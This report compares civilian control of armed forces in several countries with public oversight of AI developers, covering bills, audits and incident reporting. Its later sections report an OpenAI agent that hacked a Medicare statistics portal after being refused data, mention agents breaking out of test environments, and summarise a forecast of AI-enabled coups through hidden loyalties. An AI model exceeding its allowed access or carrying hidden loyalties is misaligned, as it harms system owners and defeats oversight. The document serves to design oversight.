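| Create a civilian-led ministry | Direct access to the head of government, the final say on plans | Heads of the services |
| Open the budget | Private income, free choice of weapons | Officers who buy equipment or run military companies |
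| Give parliament a role | Secrecy | The services, and often the ministry too |
| Limit military courts | Protection from civilian prosecutors | Anyone who took part in abuses, whatever their rank |

The early steps toward civilian oversight mainly hurt senior officers, whom a government can retire on generous terms. Trials can threaten people throughout the ranks, so they may unite an army against the government. Argentina put its former military rulers on trial in 1985. As prosecutors moved on to more junior officers, army units mutinied in April 1987. Within two months, Congress passed a law that shielded most of those junior officers from prosecution.

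Parliament can't check a budget that three services prepare separately and in secret, so it helps to first have a ministry that can put the figures together. According to Woodworth's review of Serra's 2010 book *The Military Transition*, the main parties should agree on military reform early, because otherwise each will seek the army's support. Serra also advises ministers to ask generals for their opinions but never to negotiate with them.

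Serra ranks armies by how much autonomy they keep. The most autonomous see themselves as guardians of the nation who stand above politics. Others veto particular reforms, or only keep civilians out of military affairs. Some accept civilian authority but disobey certain orders, and the least autonomous let civilians direct both their organisation and their operations.

Serra is generalising partly from a programme he ran himself, and his sequence of reforms makes the old regime's victims wait longest for justice. Spain largely avoided trials through a 1977 amnesty that covered the dictatorship's officials, so Spanish officers had less to fear from democracy than Argentine officers did.

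### Spain before and after the coup attempt

General Francisco Franco ruled Spain until his death in November 1975. In 1977 the government merged the separate army, navy and air force ministries. It also put a board of joint chiefs, separate from the government, at the head of the military chain of command. Serra explained in a lecture at Oxford, *La política española de defensa* (1986), that this left the defence minister's role undefined. A 1980 law made the prime minister responsible for directing a war but gave him no clear authority over the armed forces.

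On 23 February 1981 Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led about 200 Civil Guards into Spain's parliament and took its members hostage, while a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos telephoned commanders and appeared on television in uniform to oppose the coup, which collapsed the next day. The new defence ministry had not stopped the coup, whose failure depended heavily on the king's personal authority over officers who had served Franco.

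Spain's Socialists won the election of October 1982, and Serra became defence minister. Most of the armed forces reacted badly to the result, according to Navajas Zubeldia's *No más golpes de Estado* ("No more coups"), and Serra moved cautiously in his first year. A law of January 1984 gave the prime minister direct authority over the forces and reduced the joint chiefs to advisers. It also created a chief of the defence staff under the minister.

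Serra paired unwelcome changes with higher pay. In June 1984 the government raised military pay by amounts ranging from 15.5 percent for sergeants to 33.2 percent for the highest-ranking generals and admirals. It also planned to cut officer numbers by about 12 percent, from 66,505 to 58,223. Officers who volunteered to leave kept their full pay. Serra told his cabinet that if they were going to shrink the forces, they should pay those who remained properly.

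The reforms also moved troops away from the cities. Franco had spread units across the country to control the population. Serra's ministry concentrated them in bases with room to train. The Basque separatist group ETA was killing officers to provoke the army into intervening, and some officers wanted to join the fight against it. The government refused, which kept the army out of domestic security.

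Reform of the military courts came late in the sequence. Under a 1945 code, the general commanding a region had final authority over military court judgments. Laws passed from 1985 on put professional lawyers in charge of these courts, limited them to military crimes and allowed appeals to the Supreme Court. Civilian courts now tried rebellion, so future plotters could not expect fellow officers to judge them.

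These reforms contributed to Spain's success, but Serra also had advantages. He said he could work faster than his predecessors because democracy had been consolidated. One of his officials recalled that officers who had served abroad, mostly from the navy and air force, were the quickest to accept the need for change. Money may have helped too. Serra justified the cuts by citing a tight budget, but Navajas Zubeldia notes that the limits were not rigid and that spending changed course only in 1986, once civilians were more secure.

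The sequence also fits some armies better than others. Olivas Osuna (2012) points out in *Civilian Control of the Military in Portugal and Spain* that the Spanish military obstructed democracy, whereas the Portuguese military overthrew its country's dictatorship and led the transition. Portuguese civilians therefore had to remove from politics the officers who had made elections possible. Even in Spain, the dictatorship still affects relations between civilians and the military, according to the Arab Reform Initiative's *The democratic consolidation of the military administration*.

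### Chile's copper money

Chile's military ruler, General Augusto Pinochet, handed the presidency to an elected civilian in March 1990 but remained army commander until 1998, and the president could not dismiss him. In May 1993, after news that the authorities were again investigating army payments to Pinochet's son, soldiers in combat dress gathered at the army's headquarters near the presidential palace. The government later had the case dropped. Presidents regained the power to dismiss commanders only in 2005.

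The armed forces also had their own income. A secret law from 1958, which Pinochet's regime made more generous, gave them a share of copper revenue to buy weapons. Under the law's final version, they received 10 percent of the value of exports by Codelco, the state copper company, and the treasury made up any shortfall below a set minimum. A rise in the copper price could therefore increase their income even if Chile faced no new threat. Congress did not vote on the amount, so it could not use the money to demand information or a change of policy.

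Secrecy also made the money easier to steal. In 2015 the magazine *The Clinic* reported that army officers had used false invoices to embezzle copper funds. Chile published the law in 2016 and repealed it in 2019, replacing the guaranteed income with a multi-year equipment fund that governments finance through the budget.

The repeal came 29 years after the return to democracy. Serra regards the budget as a minister's best tool, but until then Chilean civilians controlled only part of it. They still regained control over the commanders 14 years before they gained control of the copper money, so some reforms do not require opening the budget first.

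### Indonesia after 1998

Under President Suharto, a general, Indonesia's armed forces had a "dual function" as defenders of the country and participants in government. Officers ran provinces and ministries, and the military had reserved seats in parliament. After Suharto resigned in May 1998, the armed forces gave up this doctrine. The government separated the police from the military and appointed a civilian defence minister. The military lost its reserved seats in 2004.

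A law passed that year allowed serving officers to work in only ten civilian institutions, mostly connected with defence, intelligence or rescue. Officers who wanted any other civilian post had to leave the military first. The law also gave the government five years to take over the military's businesses, but the government only partly did so.

The military kept power in other ways. The army retained territorial commands that run alongside the civilian administration down to the villages, and military courts continued to try soldiers for ordinary crimes. The reforms had therefore gone furthest in the top rows of the table above and least far in the bottom rows.

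In March 2025 Indonesia's parliament raised the number of civilian institutions open to serving officers from 10 to 14. The additions included the attorney general's office and the agencies for counterterrorism, disaster relief and maritime security. The same law raised retirement ages and gave the military new tasks in cyber defence. President Prabowo Subianto, who had taken office the previous October, is a former general and was once Suharto's son-in-law.

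The government argued that officers had useful skills for these agencies and would still have to resign before taking any other civilian job. The argument about skills is fair for disaster relief, where the army has helicopters and trained people, but much weaker for prosecutors, because an officer in the attorney general's office may have to handle a case against other officers. The political scientist Louis Goodman, whose work Serra describes, suggests asking whether a new military task will crowd out civilians, turn the armed forces into an interest group or distract them from defence. Long-term posts in civilian agencies are more likely to have these effects than a few weeks of flood relief.

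Indonesians still elect their president and parliament, and soldiers have no reserved seats, so the new law falls short of a return to Suharto's system. But officers had already taken posts that the 2004 law did not allow, and the new law legalised part of that practice. Reformers had relied on the 2004 law's list of permitted posts, which a friendly parliament could lengthen.

### South Korea's six hours of martial law

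On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the government and sympathising with North Korea. The army chief of staff became martial law commander and issued a decree that banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. The country had not been under martial law since the generals gave up power in the late 1980s.

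South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demands it. The Assembly has 300 seats, so this took 151 votes. Police blocked the gates, so some members climbed the fence, while staff inside piled furniture against the doors to keep soldiers out. At about 1 a.m. the 190 members who had reached the chamber, including 18 from President Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. Troops began to leave, and Yoon lifted the order at about 4:30 a.m.

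Most senior commanders obeyed the order to deploy. Special forces landed by helicopter and broke windows to enter the Assembly building, and other troops went to the election commission. Some officers obeyed slowly or only in part. One delayed the helicopters by refusing them clearance through restricted airspace. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun later testified that he had received an order to drag legislators out and had told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. The special forces commander testified that Yoon had given him a similar order by telephone. Yoon denied trying to stop the vote.

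The constitutional rule worked because it was simple and needed no cooperation from the army or the courts. But members needed time to reach the chamber, and a faster or more ruthless operation might have prevented the vote. Memories of earlier military rule probably helped too, since they brought crowds to the Assembly and gave soldiers reason to doubt their orders.

An elected civilian gave the orders, so officers who believed that civilian control meant doing whatever the president said would have helped him shut down parliament. Officers also needed to know the constitutional limits on his authority and be willing to act on them.

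Kim Yong-hyun, the defence minister who proposed martial law, was a retired general. All his predecessors since the 1961 coup had also come from the military. Yoon, Kim and the head of military counterintelligence had attended the same high school. In April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, and in July his successor, Lee Jae-myung, appointed Ahn Gyu-back as the first civilian defence minister in 64 years. Ahn had spent many years on the Assembly's defence committee.

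A civilian minister may have weaker ties to the generals a president would need for a coup. But the minister could be loyal to the president, so parliament still needs the power to end martial law.

### Ukraine buys weapons during a war

Ukraine has never had a military government, but it inherited a secretive Soviet defence system and has had to reform it under attack. Early in the full-scale war with Russia, officials exempted most military purchases from the normal rules on competition and publicity to buy quickly and hide deliveries from Russia.

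In January 2023 the journalist Yuriy Nikolov reported that Ukraine's defence ministry had agreed to pay 17 hryvnias per egg, when eggs cost about seven in Kyiv shops. The ministry called the price a technical error, but a deputy minister resigned. Parliament soon required the ministry to publish the prices of goods such as food and clothing, which reveal little about military operations. A dispute over the price of winter jackets followed, and Defence Minister Oleksii Reznikov lost his job in September.

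The ministry then moved purchasing to two agencies, one for weapons and one for food, clothing and other supplies. This separated the officials who decide what the army needs from those who negotiate with suppliers. A supervisory board was meant to protect the weapons agency from political pressure. In January 2025 the board voted to extend the contract of the agency's head, Maryna Bezrukova, but Reznikov's successor, Rustem Umerov, replaced her anyway. Umerov said the agency had failed to meet the army's needs. Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau began investigating whether he had abused his power.

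Late deliveries can kill soldiers, so Umerov's complaint could have been a good reason to change the agency's leadership. But he overrode the board instead of persuading it, which made it harder for later board members to believe that their votes counted. The egg contract is more encouraging because the government could publish prices even during an invasion without revealing troop locations to Russia.

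### Measuring who decides

The political scientists Aurel Croissant, David Kuehn and colleagues measure civilian control by asking who decides in five areas. In *Civil-Military Relations*, Bruneau and Croissant (2019) describe a scale from full civilian control to complete military dominance.

| Area | What it covers | An example of military influence |
|---|---|---|
| Elite recruitment | How people gain political office | Indonesia's reserved seats, until 2004 |
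| Public policy | National policy other than security and defence | Indonesian officers in government under Suharto |
| Internal security | Public order, counterterrorism, domestic intelligence | Franco's troops stationed to control Spanish cities |
| National defence | Doctrine, deployments, the conduct of war | Spain's separate joint chiefs, until 1984 |
| Military organisation | Money, equipment, training, appointments | Chile's copper income, until 2019 |

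Researchers place a country on the scale by looking at both formal rules and what happens in practice. A government may have the legal right to appoint generals, for example, but always accept the army's list. Judging each area separately is more informative than giving a single score, because civilians may gain control of some areas before others. Chile's civilian governments ran the economy and foreign policy for years before they controlled the money for weapons.

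The ratings depend on experts' judgement, especially where decisions are secret. They also record who makes a decision, not whether it is lawful or wise. An elected president who orders troops into parliament is still a civilian making decisions about the army, so a high rating gives little warning of a crisis like South Korea's.

Bruneau and Croissant assess effectiveness separately. They consider winning wars a poor test, because most armed forces seldom fight other states and deterrence succeeds when no attack comes. They ask instead whether a country has a long-term defence plan, institutions that can carry it out, and enough money, people and equipment.

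### Albania: have civilians taken too much?

Sami Neziri, a retired Albanian colonel, argues that civilians have weakened his country's forces by managing them too closely. In *Democratic Control and Management System in the Armed Forces* (Neziri), he describes how the defence ministry took over appointments after 2008. Until 2007 the chief of the general staff could appoint officers up to lieutenant colonel, and the heads of the forces could promote officers up to captain. A minister's order removed these powers. The ministry also controls modernisation funds, and the general staff has no part in spending the budget.

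Some results were bad. Ministers chose army officers to command the navy and left senior posts empty for two or three years. Dozens of officers whom the ministry had dismissed unlawfully won in court, but the ministry paid them to stay at home instead of giving them work. Neziri wants the ministry and parliament to approve and check the budget, and the armed forces to plan and spend it.

The timing does not fit his explanation very well. Albania decided to scrap its old tanks, aircraft, artillery and missiles before the ministry's takeover in 2008. The equipment included 120 American-made armoured vehicles that Italy had donated. A 2006 study that Neziri cites reported that a new government discharged about 1,500 officers as appointees of the rival party. So political interference and the loss of equipment began while commanders still had some powers over personnel.

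Neziri's survey evidence is also weak. In 2022, 88.5 percent of respondents thought Albania could not protect its sovereignty alone. That is a reasonable opinion in a small country that relies on allies, but it has little bearing on who should promote captains. He gives no measure of readiness before and after 2008. A comparison with a similar country that left promotions to its generals would be more persuasive.

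Spain shows that a strong defence ministry need not weaken the forces. Serra concentrated the main decisions on money and equipment in his ministry while modernising the services. But he also built a staff, agreed long-term plans with the military and left a chief of defence in charge of joint operations.

Neziri argues more convincingly that civilian control is not necessarily democratic. A 2000 law let Albania's parliament approve the defence budget separately, but the 2014 law that replaced it removed that right. Ministers gained power over the armed forces while parliament's control over ministers weakened. Returning routine promotions to commanders might keep party politics out of the junior ranks, but unless parliament is also strengthened, ministers could still fill the top posts with their supporters.

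### What NATO membership conditions achieved

After communism collapsed in 1989, many analysts feared that armies in central and eastern Europe would seize power. Born, Caparini and Fluri conclude in *Security Sector Reform and Democracy in Transitional Societies* that these fears were exaggerated. Communist parties had controlled their armies closely, and officers had little tradition of governing. The first step was therefore easier for reformers there than for those in Indonesia or Chile.

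The prospect of joining NATO and the European Union gave governments a strong reason to continue building civilian oversight. In 1994 Poland's president, Lech Wałęsa, encouraged senior generals to vote against their own defence minister, who soon lost his job. Poland wanted to join NATO, which expected new members to have democratic control of their forces. A law that took effect in 1996 put the general staff under the defence minister, and Poland joined NATO in 1999.

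Outside pressure did more to change laws than to supply people who could apply them. Born and colleagues found that the region still lacked civilian defence experts inside and outside government, a shortage that persisted in Poland's defence ministry long after the country joined NATO.

Membership conditions also have much less influence once a country has joined. Neziri complains that Albanian politicians valued the armed forces only as a means of entering NATO, which Albania did in 2009. NATO has not always insisted on democracy, either. Portugal was a founding member under a dictatorship, and Turkey remained a member after its army seized power in 1960 and 1980. Spain joined in 1982, after the failed coup but before Serra's main reforms, so the wish to qualify for membership cannot explain those reforms.

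### Oversight bodies that exist only on paper

A country can copy another's defence committee or audit office without giving the new body the information or authority it needs to work. Transparency International Defence & Security, an anti-corruption group, tries to detect this gap with its Government Defence Integrity Index. Local researchers assess the safeguards against corruption in each country's politics, finances, personnel, military operations and procurement, both in law and in practice. The group grades the results from A (very low risk) to F (critical risk).

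The previous edition, published between 2019 and 2021, rated 62 percent of countries at high to critical corruption risk, according to Security Magazine's *62% of countries face high corruption risk in defense and security* (2021). The 2025 edition covers about 60 countries and is being released in stages. The first results, released in March 2026, cover 17 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Transparency International Defence & Security's *Resilience at Risk* (2026) reports that all 17 face high, very high or critical risk, although some have strengthened their safeguards since 2020.

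*High stakes and weak safeguards* (Clamadieu, Ofori-Mensah and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the 17 countries it covers have formal oversight institutions, but these often lack authority. Governments withhold information from legislators and auditors and rarely act on their findings. Military operations had the lowest average score, 12 out of 100, and none of the countries has a military doctrine that deals with corruption at every level of an operation.

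The index measures protection against corruption, not the amount stolen. A country could gain points by writing a doctrine that its officers ignore, although the index also scores practice, which should limit the gain. The African results do not show whether the rest of the world has improved since 2020.

Brigadier General Dan Kuwali, who heads Malawi's defence college, found that 28 of the 45 African countries that publish a military budget leave out some spending. He gave the figure to ADF, a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command. The magazine also reports that 40 to 60 percent of legislators lose or leave their seats at each election. A new member of a defence committee may need years to learn what spending the budget omits.

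In October 2023 a military raid in Garu, in northern Ghana, left one man dead and dozens in hospital. Parliament summoned the national security minister the next month, but he said he could not give a full account because the matter was before the courts. The hearing still gave the local member a chance to demand an investigation in public, which many African legislatures do not provide.

South Africa's military ombudsman is outside the chain of command and takes complaints from the public as well as from soldiers. It received 2,752 complaints in its first eight years and resolved 95 percent of them, though this figure does not show how often it found in the complainant's favour.

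In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Bertin Mubonzi, the president of parliament's defence committee, said the committee's work had helped to double the defence budget in a year, according to ADF. Mubonzi also leads an investigation into officers who take money meant for soldiers at the front, and the investigators have to worry about their own safety. The larger budget could give those officers more to steal.

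## Using these designs for public oversight of AI developers

Like armed forces, AI developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models) know much more about their own work than the governments that might oversee them do. A few people inside a company may control a powerful technology that outsiders can't examine.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) take the comparison furthest in *AI-enabled coups*, which considers future AI systems that surpass top human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think company leaders, heads of state and military officials are most likely to use such systems to seize power, even in an established democracy. A leader could make an AI workforce loyal only to himself, or someone could train a hidden loyalty into systems that other people trust. A small group could also keep the most dangerous abilities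 to itself.

During South Korea's six hours of martial law, President Yoon needed soldiers to carry out his orders, and some of them stalled. The worry is that a leader with an obedient AI workforce would depend on fewer people who might refuse.

This is a forecast, and part of it assumes one group can stay ahead. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, an essay about an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, predicts that rivals will catch up quickly. That would make a monopoly less likely, but the essay argues that it would also let smaller groups cause serious disruption. There is a case for public oversight even without the risk of coups, because an AI agent has already broken into a government website without its developer intending it.

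### How AI developers differ from armies

An army belongs to the state, so a defence minister can order an officer to hand over a file. A minister who wants a file from a company needs a law that allows the demand, and the company can challenge the demand in court. Legislatures also vote on military budgets, so a committee can withhold travel funds, for example, to obtain a document. It has no such budget to withhold from AI developers, which get most of their money from investors and customers.

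Governments decide what military information to classify and can release it, whereas an AI developer's secrets, such as how it trained a model, are mostly commercial and belong to the company. Some would also be dangerous if they leaked, especially a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company, like a defence ministry, can therefore give a good reason for secrecy while also hiding something embarrassing.

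Unlike soldiers, AI researchers can resign and join a rival. This should make it easier for them to speak up, although they may own shares that would lose value after a scandal. Inspectors can also compare developers, since a country may have several of them but normally has only one army. If one developer says a safety measure is impossible, an inspector can ask why another already uses it.

### The rules in late 2026

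Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53 does. Illinois legislators went further in SB 315 by requiring independent audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies as the main difference from the other two laws.

The EU AI Act covers the most powerful general-purpose models on the European market, including American ones. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks and protect them from theft. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. It gained these enforcement powers only in August 2026, so there is almost no record of their use yet.

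| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline for reporting | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency office |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | New office in the state's financial regulator |
| EU AI Act | In force | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
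| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Commerce Department, or the police in the 24-hour cases |
| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced when it leaked in October | 72 hours after evaluators find an imminent risk | Commerce Department |

Several governments also run institutes that test models, mostly with the developers' consent. The Commerce Secretary created the American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and no statute requires it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up federal reviews of new models, but Mollenkamp reported that these are also voluntary.

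The main federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to report on them at least every six months.

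The act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The act would also override much of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

Congress has been slow to act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

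### Anthropic's draft and its critics

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic, an AI developer, had been circulating in Congress. The bill sets thresholds for deaths and damage like those in the FRONTIER Act, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, independent evaluators would check developers, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

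In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) sets out the safety advocates' objections. Evaluators could certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public. The draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators, yet states would lose the power to set their own.

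Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic later called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, such as how it handles company security and models that escape containment.

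The objection to self-certified evaluators is strong, because an evaluator who needs repeat business has much the same problem as an inspector who works for the commander he inspects. Anthropic has a better case for involving a court, since an official might block a model for political reasons. But the FRONTIER Act addresses that risk by letting the Secretary act first and then justify the order at a quick hearing, which makes more sense when a model poses an imminent danger.

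### A standing committee and a yearly law

The armed services committees have leverage over the Pentagon because almost everyone expects their yearly bill to pass, and they have staff who spend years working on defense. Congress has no equivalent for AI. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees with many other responsibilities, and developers need nothing from Congress by a particular date.

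Congress could create such a date by making its override of state AI laws temporary. An earlier version of the bill would have overridden state laws on AI development for only three years, Mollenkamp reported. Developers would much rather follow one national law than dozens of state ones, so they would need Congress to renew the override every three years. A committee could use the renewal bill to demand documents or tighten the rules. Trahan's office does not mention an expiry date in its summary of the July bill.

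The expiry date should apply only to the protection from state laws. If the developers' own duties expired too, companies could get rid of them by helping to block the renewal.

### Inspectors who have to publish

The Pentagon's inspector general could publish an embarrassing report on the Iran war because the law gave him a right to records and required him to report every quarter.

The nearest equivalent in the FRONTIER Act is a yearly audit of every developer above a certain size. The auditor would have access to records, staff and systems, and the developer would have to publish the audit report within 30 days. But the developer would choose and pay the auditor, and could black out parts of the published report, although it would have to justify this and send the full text to the Commerce Department.

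A developer could make access difficult by requiring auditors to read documents on its premises and forbidding them to take notes or copies. It might also look at the auditors' work, as CIA employees did during the Senate's study of the agency's interrogations.

The audit would test whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework, so a company that promised little could pass easily unless Commerce used its power to set demanding minimum requirements. The licensed verifiers for the largest developers would have a broader task that includes judging whether the framework is good enough. But the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of weapons, crimes, cyberattacks and loss of control, and doesn't mention hidden loyalties, which Davidson and colleagues want auditors to look for.

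Congress itself would learn very little. From 2028 the Commerce Department would send it a yearly report on safety incidents, with the figures combined and the companies' names removed. Legislators could see, for example, that there had been 12 incidents but not that one developer was responsible for ten.

A public inspector who must publish findings would fill much of this gap. Congress could, for example, require a report within 60 days whenever an AI agent breaks into a government computer system.

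### A small group of cleared legislators

As the CIA interrogation study showed, a small group of legislators needs access to files, because briefings can mislead it.

No group of legislators has a comparable right to see AI developers' files. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive every emergency order and a report twice a year on how the Secretary had used the power. It would not automatically see the incident reports that developers send to Commerce.

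Congress could give a few members and their technical staff access to those reports. The group should handle only information that would be dangerous to publish, such as a software flaw that a model has found but nobody has fixed. Companies can disclose how often their agents break out of test environments, since that wouldn't help an attacker much. Ordinary committees should receive everything else, because the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy kept so much to itself and became a champion of the industry it oversaw.

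### A protected complaints office

Complaints about soldiers led to action when witnesses could go around the people responsible, as Germany's commissioner lets them do.

California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers only employees whose job involves managing serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may not be protected. The EU's AI Office has a confidential reporting channel, and since August 2026 EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation.

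The FRONTIER Act would let anyone send Commerce a confidential report about a critical safety incident, but Commerce would have to review only those from developers. The summary from Trahan's office also lists no protection from reprisal.

An effective office would have to answer every complaint and have the power to investigate. It should also accept complaints from contractors and foreigners. In the invented shooting case, the farmer's brother could take his complaint only to the press, and a foreign hospital hacked by an American AI agent could be in the same position.

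### What could replace control of the budget

When Congress fails to pass an appropriation, most military spending eventually has to stop. AI regulation has the opposite default. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could continue unless the Commerce Secretary intervened, and under Anthropic's draft it could continue unless a court did.

A licence that expires would come closest to an appropriation. Under a weak version in the FRONTIER Act, large developers could not build or operate the models it covers without filing a yearly statement and paying a fee. But the statement contains little more than names, addresses and owners, and the bill does not explicitly let Commerce reject it on safety grounds. The specific penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. The smallest developer in this category spends an average of at least $333 million a year on AI,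 so the fine would be about 1 percent of that. The attorney general could also ask a court to make the company comply.

A stronger licence could work like the hold on the Defense Secretary's travel money. If a developer withheld a document, the regulator could stop it from releasing new models until it handed the document over, while leaving existing services running. This would pressure the company's leaders without cutting off hospitals that rely on its software. It would not restrain a developer that cared mainly about using new models internally, so the hold might have to cover internal use too.

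Governments can also refuse to buy from a developer that rejects inspection, but this only works if the developer wants the contract. The Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic was worth $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). That is 4 percent of the three-year revenue threshold for the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Davidson and colleagues also advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which would make it easier to drop one of them.

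Controlling access to computing power may give a government more leverage, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips and only a few companies supply them. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure the FRONTIER Act uses, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A regulator could require data centres to check that a customer has a licence before starting such a run. This rule would do little about models that developers have already trained, and fewer dangerous models would exceed the threshold as training became more efficient.

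### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have. The company later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

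Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from government emails and text messages.

| Stage | Dates | Days | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds and documents the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 | Live monitoring of agents, with inspectors to check that it works |
| OpenAI tells the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 | A duty to report within 72 hours |
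| The news reaches the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 | A staffed national reporting line |

OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August and may have known about it earlier, so the first figure is a maximum and the second a minimum.

The reporting duties already in force would probably not have helped. California's law counts loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. Australia's 72-hour reporting rule covers payments to cyber extortionists, according to Protiviti (2026).

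The FRONTIER Act drops the requirement that someone be hurt. Its 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. If the breach counts as "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define, a report would have been due by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI's email. The report would have gone to the US Commerce Department, and the bill's reporting rules don't require anyone to tell Australia. A better rule would make the developer notify the owner of the hacked system at the same time.

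Even that rule would not have shortened the longest delay, which came before OpenAI knew about the breach. OpenAI found it in a review that covered billions of agent runs. A deadline that starts when a company learns of a breach gives the company no reason to look sooner, and may even reward the kind of ignorance that Senator Stennis preferred. Regulators therefore need to check how developers monitor their agents. An inspector could plant a harmless simulated break-in among an agent's tasks and time how long the company took to notice it.

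OpenAI's email to Services Australia described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later, then spent several days confirming the flaw. Government auditors had already found the agency poorly prepared to keep operating after a major cyber breach, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*.

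In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from its review of the OpenAI Medicare breach, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026)). Ministers also plan a regulator that could penalise developers for failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly" or refusing independent checks. They are considering an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop a model from causing harm (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). Unlike a reporting deadline, that offence could give developers a reason to monitor their agents.

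The government did not publish the review itself. The public learned the detailed timeline because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the correspondence and a minister handed almost 100 pages to parliament. These papers, obtained through a legislature's ordinary power to demand them, showed delays by the government as well as by OpenAI.

### Capture, expertise and leaks

Overseers may come to serve the companies they oversee. To prevent this, the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers, require them to be independent of the AI industry, and have the GAO report every year on whether they are. But the developer would still hire the verifier, so a verifier that found too many problems could lose a client. The Commerce Department could instead collect a fee from each developer and assign the verifiers itself.

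Few people can inspect a frontier model well, and many of them work for AI developers or might want to. After ministers announced the Australian plan, the head of the country's computer society asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* raises a similar concern about the American bill. Without such people, a regulator could end up like India's defence ministry, with the power to block things but too little knowledge to judge them well. It might delay harmless models and approve dangerous ones.

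Inspectors could also leak a developer's secrets. Honest staff are not enough protection, because leaks can be accidental, as Britain's Afghan data leak was. Inspectors rarely need a copy of a model's weights, and can test the model on the developer's own computers. Reading documents there is also safer, provided inspectors can keep their notes where the developer can't see them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

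A government can also use its power over a developer to punish it or to get help with something the public would oppose. Anthropic signed its Pentagon contract in July 2025, then asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026), that label is more often given to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. The designation restricted the military's use of Claude and barred defence contractors from using it in their Pentagon work.

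The Pentagon had used two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider it a national security risk to keep building Claude into its systems.

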